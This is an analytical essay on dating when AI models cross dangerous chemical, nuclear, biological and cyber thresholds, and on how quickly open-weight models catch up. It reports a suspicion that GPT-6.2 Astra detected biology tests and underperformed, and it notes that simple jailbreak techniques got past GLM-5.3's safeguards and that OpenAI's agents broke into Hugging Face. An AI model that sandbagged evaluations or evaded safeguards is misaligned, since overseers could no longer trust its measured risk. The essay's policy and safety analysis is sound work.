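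Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports separate tests of chemistry and biology on 18 models available by July 2025. The chemistry tests covered the models' knowledge of hazardous chemicals, their ability to reason about them and whether they refused inappropriate requests. The biology tests also covered whether models could find mistakes in laboratory procedures, which is closer to the help a novice would need. For the two domains together, the report could not rule out that most of the models were in its "yellow zone", where a developer should strengthen safeguards and control access, and it said that a firmer conclusion would require more detailed study.

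Only five of the 18 models were proprietary. If "most" means at least ten, at least five of the models that might have needed controlled access were open-weight, so their developers could no longer restrict who used them. The joint verdict doesn't show how many of these models raised concern because of chemistry. Like the American companies' declarations, it is a precaution and doesn't establish when a model crossed a chemical risk threshold.

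A laboratory trial like Active Site's would provide better evidence. Novices could attempt harmless chemical tasks that require similar skills, with and without AI. No such trial appears to be public, so it is unclear whether AI helps novices more in a chemistry laboratory than it did in a biology one.

### Ingredients, equipment and automated laboratories

The most thorough recent assessment is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. For this report, 15 experts spent a year studying how AI might affect the convention. They explain that illicit production used to require extensive practical experience, as well as ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers. AI can now help plan how to make a chemical, which lowers one of these barriers. *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical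 Sciences*, a 2026 review, also lists equipment, regulated ingredients and practical skill as the current limits on misuse, and adds that AI is gradually overcoming them.

AI alone cannot provide ingredients or equipment, but automated laboratories might. Customers of a "cloud laboratory" send instructions over the internet, and robots at the provider's site carry out the experiments. The OPCW's experts cite a RAND study that identified 15 organisations offering such services. In a "self-driving laboratory", AI also chooses each experiment based on the results of the last. Someone who combined AI planning with remote equipment could in principle have a complex molecule made without buying or handling the ingredients. Authorities who look for suspicious purchases would then see only part of the activity.

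Cloud laboratories could weaken the strongest reason for expecting the chemical risk from AI to come late. But their providers also have a chance to stop an attack, because they can check customers' identities, screen requests and keep records. The OPCW group found that automated laboratories were still most common in advanced research. How soon a novice could use a cloud laboratory to make a weapon depends, for now, at least as much on the providers' checks as on the AI.

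Some officials sound more certain that the danger is close. Cassandra Simmons-Brown, an American defence official, said in October 2026 that a combination of AI, automated chemistry, 3D printing and drones "is rapidly lowering traditional barriers to chemical weapon acquisition and use" (St. Kitts Nevis Observer, *International Experts Convene In London To Tackle Evolving Chemical Weapons Threats*). She gave no measurement of how far the barriers had fallen. Brackmann and colleagues remarked in 2022 that 3D printing had not developed in the way people initially feared, and her statement does not indicate whether that has changed.

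The next month, the UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* was more cautious. It said that AI "could" change the nature and prevalence of the threat, but called Russia the gravest threat to the convention. States that already know how to make chemical weapons do not need AI to use them.

No dated forecast for AI-enabled chemical weapons appears to be public. The OPCW's experts deliberately avoided speculative and long-term possibilities and instead recommended continued monitoring, which may be difficult to fund. According to *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency TASS, the director-general said that members had failed to pay about €20 million, roughly a quarter of the year's budget, and she had asked every division to pause operational activities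 from 1 December. The organisation best placed to notice if AI starts to make chemical weapons easier to produce may therefore have less capacity to monitor for it.

### Why information does not make a nuclear weapon

A nuclear explosive needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A country can enrich uranium in a large industrial plant, or make plutonium in a reactor and separate it from the used fuel. Either route takes specialised equipment, a lot of money and usually years of work, and inspectors or intelligence agencies may notice. Even a perfect explanation of the physics from a model would not give its user the uranium or plutonium.

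The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its money on Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced the material for the first bombs, and only about 4% on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons. In the 1960s, an American government laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. A small team could therefore work out a bomb design decades before AI, but small groups still haven't built nuclear weapons.

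AI could matter more to a state that already has reactors, enrichment plants or a stock of nuclear material. It might help engineers solve problems that would otherwise delay them by months, or help a government hide its purchases. The relevant measure would then be how much sooner the state obtained a weapon. A programme that starts from nothing would still need years to build and run its facilities. Even if a model crossed a nuclear threshold tomorrow, a catastrophe that depended on new material would therefore come much later. Theft could shorten the delay, but a thief's main problem is getting past guards and locks.

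Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, so they do not need enriched uranium or plutonium. An attacker might steal radioactive sources from hospitals or factories. The attack would probably cause contamination and panic but few deaths. In 1987, scrap collectors in the Brazilian city of Goiânia opened an abandoned radiotherapy machine. About 250 people were contaminated and four died. An attack could cause enough property damage to meet California's definition, but AI would probably contribute little to it because the basic idea is simple and widely known.

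### Testing models on nuclear weapons

Because much of the relevant information is secret, Anthropic relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to test its models. Testing began in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous information from Claude in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that a presidential memorandum in October 2024 told the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI in classified settings.

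Anthropic sensibly keeps the results private, because a detailed account of a model's nuclear knowledge could itself be dangerous. But this means government experts could conclude that a model had crossed a nuclear threshold without the public ever learning the date.

The tests did lead to a public safeguard, a classifier that Anthropic built using the NNSA's list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, the company checked the classifier on more than 300 invented prompts. It caught 94.8% of the worrying ones, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

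Those figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were worrying, whereas almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. The test had only about 80 harmless prompts, so a classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts would have had a better than 40% chance of flagging none of them. If the true rate was 1% and one in 1,000 real nuclear conversations was worrying, then in 100,000 conversations the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 worrying ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so fewer than one flag in ten would be correct.

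The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic tried it on part of Claude's real traffic. It flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second system classified them as harmless after reviewing several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. It therefore seems useful as a first filter, although it provides no protection when people run an open-weight model on their own computers.

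The classifier affects who can get nuclear help from Claude, but it is not evidence of how much help Claude could give. No company appears to have announced that a model crossed a nuclear threshold, and there appears to be no public forecast of when one might. A forecaster can reasonably expect AI to make little difference for years to a group without nuclear material, but there is too little public evidence to estimate when it could make a difference to a state that already has the material.

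### AI in military command

AI could also contribute to a nuclear catastrophe without helping anyone build a weapon. The nuclear powers already have roughly 12,000 warheads, so the shortage of fissile material does not prevent their use. Armed forces might rely on AI to interpret warnings of an attack or advise commanders, and a mistake by the AI could lead a government to launch. In 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An officer in his position might be less willing to doubt software that was usually right, or have less time to do so.

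A capability threshold is a poor way to date the danger from AI in nuclear command. An unreliable model could be more dangerous there than a highly capable one, and a model that could not help build a bomb could still misread a radar signal. The danger would begin when a nuclear state started to depend on AI for warning or advice. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement still allows AI to shape what those humans believe is happening, and outsiders may not learn when a military starts using it that way.

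## Which domain becomes dangerous first

No public date exists for a chemical or nuclear crossing, so in practice the question is whether biology or cyber operations came first. OpenAI is the only one of the three main developers with two levels in both domains, and its declarations put them in opposite orders:

| OpenAI's level | Biology and chemistry | Cyber operations | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
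| High | July 2025 (precaution) | February 2026 (precaution) | November 2026 |
| Critical | Not declared | September 2026 | Not declared |

OpenAI's models reached its High threshold in biology almost seven months before they did in cyber operations, but they reached Critical in cyber operations first. In early December 2026, they had still not reached Critical in biology. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol are rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. Even OpenAI's biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, has those ratings. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that a cheap model whose suggested uses include typing invoices into accounting software is also Critical in cybersecurity.

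Anthropic's ratings can't settle which domain becomes dangerous first, because the company has no cyber threshold. On biology, its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 says that the model has reached CB-1 but falls short of CB-2, a judgement the company holds "with some uncertainty". Anthropic reached the same verdict on CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November, and Mowshowitz agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

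### Why the order reverses

A model can meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyber operations using software alone, whereas both ways of meeting the Critical threshold in biology eventually require a laboratory. The High threshold in biology is much lower, since a model only has to help a novice, and OpenAI applied it as a precaution.

A biological crossing also takes longer to confirm, because it typically requires "costly and slow" laboratory experiments, as Jasper Götting, SecureBio's head of AI research, said in a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times in September 2026. Let t be the date on which a model crosses a threshold and L the time it takes someone to confirm this. Outsiders then see the crossing at:

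confirmed date = t + L

The delay L could be one month in cyber operations, roughly what OpenAI needed for GPT-6 Astra, and eight months in biology, the time from the start of Active Site's trial to its results. A model could then cross the biological threshold up to seven months before the cyber threshold and still appear to cross it second. Developers can shorten the delay with a precautionary declaration, but only if they are worried enough to make one.

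OpenAI seems to expect that it will eventually declare a model Critical in biology. In the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company says it is "beginning to prepare for crossing our Critical threshold" and is developing four scenarios to guide its safeguards. Mowshowitz takes this to mean the biological threshold, which fits the context. He doubts that GPT-6.2 Astra has crossed it, but he is not confident.

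He also suspects that the model detected some of the biology tests and underperformed. Scores on OpenAI's High-level tests did fall slightly, while Sequitur Research found large improvements in its own evaluation. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the tests measure different skills. However, OpenAI reported more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra detected when it was being tested, so its biology scores are slightly weaker evidence of safety than the same scores from an earlier model would be.

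### Forecasts for biology since 2023

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made one of the earliest dated forecasts in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee that July. He said there was a "substantial risk" that within two to three years AI could supply all the missing knowledge for a large-scale biological attack, unless developers added safeguards. He was also concerned about cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear technology, but "especially biology". He dated this risk separately from AGI, putting the loss of control over highly autonomous systems in a longer-term category.

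Amodei based the forecast partly on a six-month study Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts, which found that the models of 2023 could fill in some of the difficult steps, though incompletely and unreliably. He then extrapolated from growth in the inputs to AI. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chips doubled in speed every one to two years, and algorithms became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, or about 180 to 8,000 times over three years. That range is wide, and the calculation doesn't show how much growth a model needs before it can supply the last missing step.

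Amodei's forecast window ran from July 2025 to July 2026. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a model as High in July 2025, so he was about right on when developers would feel obliged to act. Whether he was right about the capability is much less clear. In Active Site's trial, at the start of the window, the models did not supply everything the novices lacked. The forecast is also hard to score because he gave no probability and developers did add safeguards.

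OpenAI's notice of June 2025 had a shorter horizon. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI exec warns of growing risk* (2025) reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected "some of the successors of our o3 reasoning model" to reach High. ChatGPT agent, from the same family as o3, reached it 29 days after the notice. But OpenAI was predicting its own decision, possibly about a model it was already testing, so its success is weak evidence that anyone can foresee a capability.

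*AI and Biological Risk*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures from the second half of 2025, is more useful because it divides biology into four thresholds. The post distinguishes help with known weapons from help with the research needed for new ones, and asks when novices and experts would get each:

| Help from a general-purpose model | Median date in the post | Position in early December 2026 |
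|---|---|---|
| Experts, known weapons | Already passed | OpenAI said in 2025 that its models could help experts plan this |
| Novices, known weapons | Late 2025 | Anthropic judged in 2026 that its models had crossed CB-1 |
| Experts, new weapons | Late 2026 | Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has declared this |
| Novices, new weapons | Early 2028 | Still open |

The post based its date for experts and new weapons on progress in software tasks. It assumed that a model could substantially help an expert once it reliably completed tasks that take a person eight hours. Starting from METR's measurement for GPT-5 and assuming that the length of tasks models can complete doubles every four months, the post projected an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks by about December 2026.

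On that trend, a model would complete tasks of about 2.4 hours at 80% reliability by May 2026. METR had measured 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview by then, so software skill improved, if anything, faster than forecast. Yet neither company has declared that the corresponding biological threshold has been reached. The declarations may be late, but it is at least as likely that skill at long programming tasks is a poor guide to skill at inventing biological threats. The post calls METR's figures "at best very weak proxies" for biology.

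It also shows how precautionary declarations make forecasts harder to score. It quotes a 37% forecast that Anthropic would announce an ASL-3 system before the end of 2025, although Anthropic had already applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May. The forecasters may have been unsure whether safeguards applied as a precaution counted. The figure deserves little weight as a prediction because there were few forecasters.

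### Expecting biology to follow cyber

After Mythos Preview and the attacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, people began to describe biology as the next field to become dangerous. The Financial Times article reports that a growing number of AI executives and biosecurity experts hold this view. Amodei, who singled out biology in 2023, had said in June that the industry had "the benefit of seeing the window turn on for cyber" and would need similar vetted-access programmes for science.

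Jason Hausenloy, policy lead at the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation in San Francisco, anticipated "a Mythos moment for AI and Bio" in the next year, that is, by about September 2027. He thought the same period could also bring either a disruption on the scale of the Hugging Face hack or a real bioweapon incident affecting a whole society. A Mythos moment presumably means a sudden and widely recognised jump in ability, which could happen without anyone being hurt. The bioweapon incident is a far stronger prediction, and he gave no probability for any of these events.

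So far the evidence for such a jump is thin. SecureBio found no distinct step up between September and November, and other specialists are less sure of the timing. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology, says in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* that "we don't know exactly how fast AI capabilities in biology will advance". David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told the Financial Times that scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist also at Stanford, thinks chatbots have had a relatively limited net effect on biological risk so far but expects this could change as models built for biology improve, according to a New York Times analysis relayed by the Greek site enikos.gr.

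### A benchmark that fell five years early

The most detailed forecasts come from two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the first, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams et al., 2025), 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated how that probability would change if AI passed various tests by early 2026.

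According to the institute's summary of the study, 78% of the experts had doctorates and 59% had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The researchers recruited them from leading molecular biology laboratories, think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity.

The median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year, and at 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Several other capabilities had a similar effect. Most participants expected the capabilities in the survey to arrive between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The researchers and SecureBio then had teams of virologists take the test, and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the best team by April 2025. Models had probably also passed a second test, which used long written questions about biological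 threats.

An error of more than five years is serious, especially as the respondents had completed the survey only months before. But it does not necessarily mean that the annual risk is now 1.5%. When asked to imagine the result in early 2026, people who expected it after 2030 may have pictured AI advancing much faster in every respect. The result then came without such rapid progress in other areas.

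Two other results suggest that the 1.5% is only a rough estimate. When Williams and colleagues asked about AI that enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert gave 1.25%, slightly less than for the written test. This is hard to justify, because being able to make a virus is much closer to an attack than being able to answer questions about viruses. The generalists also reacted less to the written test than the experts, who expected the risk to increase fivefold. *AI and Biological Risk* gives the generalists' medians as 0.38% before and 0.7% after, slightly less than double.

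The groups' estimates were closer for a combination of three abilities: helping 10% of non-experts make influenza, producing plausible attack plans, and helping non-experts obtain dangerous DNA nine times out of ten. The experts' median rose to 2.3% and the generalists' to 3%. Both groups thought the increase was avoidable. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza, the experts' median fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against attempts to bypass safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

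### Too optimistic about novices in the laboratory

The institute's second survey produced the opposite error. Before Active Site's results came out, it asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict what share of novices would complete the three core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

| Group | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
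| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The median forecast for people with AI was five times too high. The virologists' estimates were the least accurate, mainly because they overestimated novices in general. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, which is close to the researchers' later estimate. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. There were only 17 virologists, so the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

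Three months later, 65 of the respondents saw the results and reconsidered their estimates of the risk that a human-caused outbreak in 2028 would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

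Before they saw the results, these respondents gave a median of 0.3%, the same as the baseline in the first survey, although AI had already matched the virologists. If they had known about the test and agreed with the first group's conditional forecast, we would expect a figure nearer 1.5%. The comparison is rough because the two surveys had different participants, but it is another reason not to use 1.5% as an estimate of today's risk.

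Individual forecasts also varied enormously around the medians. In the initial survey, a quarter of respondents gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. The range narrowed in the follow-up, but respondents had by then seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial results, so some of the narrowing may reflect people moving towards the group.

### What the two errors mean for dating

Respondents in the second survey made their forecasts after models had begun to beat experts on written tests, so they may have overcorrected for the first group's mistake.

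Biological forecasts based on written tests have tended to give dates that were too late, but the one forecast about physical work that researchers have been able to check was too early. Forecasters therefore can't fix biological timelines by moving every date earlier. The gap between a model knowing enough and a novice being able to do the work is probably longer than either group of forecasters assumed.

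The follow-up survey gives a rough date for the later stage. Respondents expected 7% of people with AI to complete the core tasks if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Their median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7% if 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it, and 1.3% if half succeeded with AI. Three-quarters of respondents expected a success rate with AI of no more than 15% in 2030, so on these forecasts a fivefold uplift would come in the next decade.

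The respondents' forecast of an 11% success rate on the core tasks in 2030 may be too low. Rodriguez and colleagues estimated that better advice alone could have doubled the success rate on the DNA task. If that task was the main obstacle, current models might already bring the success rate on the core tasks close to 11%. Respondents had also just learned that they had been too optimistic, which can lead people to overcorrect.

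The forecasts for a 2026 trial also look more precise than they are. The middle half of respondents gave figures between 6% and 7.5%. With 77 people in the AI group, exactly five would have to succeed for the result to fall in that range. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, the result would fall outside the range by chance more than 80% of the time. A repeat trial in which eight people succeeded would be only weak evidence that the models had improved.

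### Demonstrated ability

Cyber operations are the first dangerous domain if the test is where AI has visibly done something dangerous. Models have broken into real organisations and found new flaws in software that millions of people use. They are still improving. On recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. But the security company Irregular found that no model could attack a fully protected target or solve the 15 hardest challenges.

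In biology, by contrast, Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project, obtaining materials for one or releasing a pathogen on its own initiative.

The closest thing to a demonstration comes from experts doing harmless research. Anthropic gave teams of specialists 16 hours to work on scientific problems with Mythos 5.2, including one about bacteriophages. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants in the phage exercise, 13 said they could not have finished in time without the model. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model overestimated how original its ideas were.

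A measure based on demonstrations will favour cyber operations as long as researchers behave responsibly, because nobody can safely demonstrate making a biological weapon. We would see no demonstrations in biology whether the capability did not exist or existed but had not been misused.

### Expected deaths and expected losses

Biology probably comes first if we rank the domains by how many people they are likely to kill. A rough minimum follows from the second survey:

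expected deaths per year = 0.2% × 100,000 = 200

The biological risk of 200 expected deaths a year includes laboratory accidents and attacks that have nothing to do with AI. Suppose AI is responsible for only a tenth of it, or 20 expected deaths a year. AI would add as much risk through cyberattacks if it caused one extra attack every two and a half years that killed 50 people, but no publicly known cyberattack has killed that many. The true figure for biology could be much higher, because 100,000 deaths is the survey's minimum and COVID-19 killed millions. A nuclear war could kill more people still, but nobody has estimated how much AI adds to its probability.

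Cyber operations rank first by expected monetary cost. An outbreak that cost $1 trillion and had a 0.2% chance of happening each year would have an expected cost of $2 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues give an illustrative figure of $67.9 billion for the harm that public access to a model like Mythos Preview would add through cybercrime. If that figure is ten times too high, cybercrime still ranks above the $1 trillion outbreak, but below a $10 trillion outbreak with the same probability.

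Some surveys combine the domains and so cannot be used to rank them. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland asked 272 researchers about 24 risks from AI, according to the Iraqi broadcaster Alsumaria's report *الخبراء في حيرة بسبب مرض مميت يصممه الذكاء الاصطناعي*. The respondents gave a 12% chance that AI-enabled weapons and other means of mass harm would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, even with efforts to reduce the risk, and more than 20% without them. Over five years, 12% is about 2.5% a year, or about twelve times the 0.2% for outbreaks. But the survey counted anything that killed more than a million people or did $100 billion of damage as a catastrophe, so a single very expensive cyberattack would qualify.

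### The ranking from 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, just before the launch of ChatGPT. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated their forecasts in teams. Bridget Williams and the institute report that every group considered biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause human extinction or to kill at least a tenth of humanity.

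Many participants doubted that any state or group would choose biological weapons over bombs or poisons, because biological weapons are hard to aim and expensive to develop. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want biological weapons as a deterrent, and that better technology could make them cheaper or easier to aim.

The numbers behind the ranking are very uncertain. Biology experts gave a 1% chance that natural or engineered pathogens would cause human extinction by 2100, while superforecasters gave 0.012%. Only seven biology experts answered the final survey. The institute recruited some of its experts through organisations concerned with existential risk, so they were probably more worried than their colleagues.

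The ranking does not contradict the one by expected deaths, because an event that kills 100,000 people is far below the tournament's threshold. It also compares overlapping categories, since an epidemic that someone created with AI's help could count under AI, as the cause, or under pathogens, as the means. Williams and the institute suggest that some experts may have been thinking of an AI system that deliberately releases a pathogen. That could explain why the experts' overall estimates for pathogens were much higher than the superforecasters', although the two groups broadly agreed about laboratory escapes and biological weapons.

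## How quickly a dangerous capability becomes widely available

The first domain in which a model crosses a dangerous threshold may not be the first in which many people can use the new capability. The first model to cross a threshold is usually closed, so people can use it only through its developer's service. The developer can choose its customers, monitor them, block requests and withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy, and nobody can recall it.

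Access to AI models with hazardous cyber capabilities widened in stages during 2026. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack, and offered it only to vetted partners. On 23 April OpenAI gave the public access, with safeguards, to GPT-5.5, which could also complete the attack. Open-weight models with similar abilities followed in the summer. The capability therefore became widely available either 16 days or several months after Anthropic's announcement, depending on how much we trust OpenAI's safeguards.

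The diffusion lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability and the wide availability of models that match it:

date of wide access = crossing date + diffusion lag

Most published measurements compare closed models with open-weight ones, so they leave out the stage when the public can use a closed model with safeguards.

### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggested that governments treat the lag before a dangerous capability becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which they know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She was responding to people who want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely.

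Toner notes that building the best model gets more expensive every year, while reproducing any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government that wants to stop novices from making a known weapon has to control access to a fixed level of ability, so it must monitor more and more people who have less and less computing power. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed ever less uranium, until the traces in the soil made anyone with a large plot of land a suspect. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute adds that even nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and were enforceable partly because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

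Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, had already argued for reducing the harm to expect from a given level of diffusion. Toner's version adds a deadline. It also allows preparation to begin before the crossing, if someone can see it coming:

preparation time = warning before the crossing + diffusion lag

Toner thought the buffer had already begun in biology, citing OpenAI's February 2025 warning that its models were close to helping novices create biological threats. OpenAI first treated a model as having High biological capability almost five months later. If that was when the threshold was crossed, the warning added that much time to prepare. If nobody notices a crossing until after it has happened, the warning time is negative.

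The idea assumes that developers disclose what their best models can do, that attackers don't get hold of those models early, and that defenders can act in time. Toner herself doubts the last assumption, because operators of critical infrastructure may be too slow to change their practices and several new threats may arrive together. A new technique could also make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She doesn't extend the argument to loss of control, because societies have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than people.

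People disagree about who benefits once a capability has spread. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks open-weight models can prevent millions of other attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. His objection is hard to answer, since a hospital with a better model would still lack the staff to replace its old software.

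### Measured lags

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in general ability. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient because an open-weight model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in only 5% of the resampled estimates. Requiring the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's lengthens the gap to six months. Even six months may be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't always release their strongest closed models.

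In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the cyber capabilities of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of earlier closed models. It estimated that the open-weight models were four to seven months behind overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate index to assess GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

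| What the researchers measured | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best available, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| General ability (Epoch AI) | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills, internal tests (AISI) | Released January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| Narrow cyber tasks (AISI) | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
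| Simulated network attacks (AISI) | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Cyber index (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

One of AISI's own results falls outside its range. On the 32-step network, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model of its time, so V4-Pro lagged by more than seven months there. The gap between open and closed models shows no clear trend. AISI concludes that the cyber gap has narrowed since 2025, but the later figure for GLM-5.3 is again six to seven months, and the gap in general ability grew slightly.

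Open-weight models can be much less capable than closed ones even if they trail by only a few months. AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, closed models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as open-weight models can if the lag is four months, and about 2.8 times as long if it is seven.

### The April crossing

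Mythos Preview provides a test of these figures. If it crossed a cyber threshold on 7 April 2026, the capability would become widely available on 7 August with a four-month lag, or on 7 November with a seven-month lag.

The first candidate, Kimi K3, arrived before either date. Its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights by 27 July, less than four months after the crossing, and TechInformed confirms that it has since published them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts. That single success would meet the minimum standard that Anterola and colleagues proposed. On average, though, Kimi K3 completed only 17 steps, compared with 22 for the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. It also never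 gained full control of the target in 41 exploit tasks, while the leading American models did so in 20 on average. By these measures, Kimi K3 was closer to the closed models of February, which implies a lag of almost six months.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, four to five months after the crossing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if its restricted release seems to have given defenders a useful head start. But Nathan Lambert, a critic of the alarm about open-weight models, also thinks GLM-5.3 reached the level of Mythos Preview (*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, 2026).

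Barry's index, which puts the lag at six to seven months, suggests a later date. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos Preview existed, so GLM-5.3 had not caught up on that measure. Applying the same lag to Mythos Preview gives October or early November. The four-month estimate was about right if Fasano and colleagues are correct, and the seven-month estimate was about right if Barry is. Either result is weak evidence about the next crossing, because AISI had warned that its figures could not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce April's unusually large jump.

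Anthropic's partners used the interval to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But published fixes can also help attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

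In early October Lambert wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. By the end of the month he was less confident, after a rush of critical vulnerability disclosures that people were calling "Black October", but he still largely holds his original view. The disclosures are ambiguous evidence because they also increase when defenders look harder for vulnerabilities.

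Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network with modern protections in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Astra was released on 3 September, so a lag of four months would give open-weight models this ability on 3 January 2027, and a lag of seven months on 3 April. AISI announced the result on 1 December, almost three months after the release. OpenAI's Critical rating in September had given defenders some warning, but not about attacks on a whole network.

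### What changes the lag

Wide access begins when any one developer releases a matching model without effective safeguards, whatever the others do:

date of wide access = earliest such release by any developer

Staged access delays the spread of a dangerous capability only if every developer with a comparable model also holds back. Anthropic could keep Mythos Preview restricted, but it could not control what Z.ai published. Governments might coordinate such restraint, although The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk do not appear to cover open-weight models so far.

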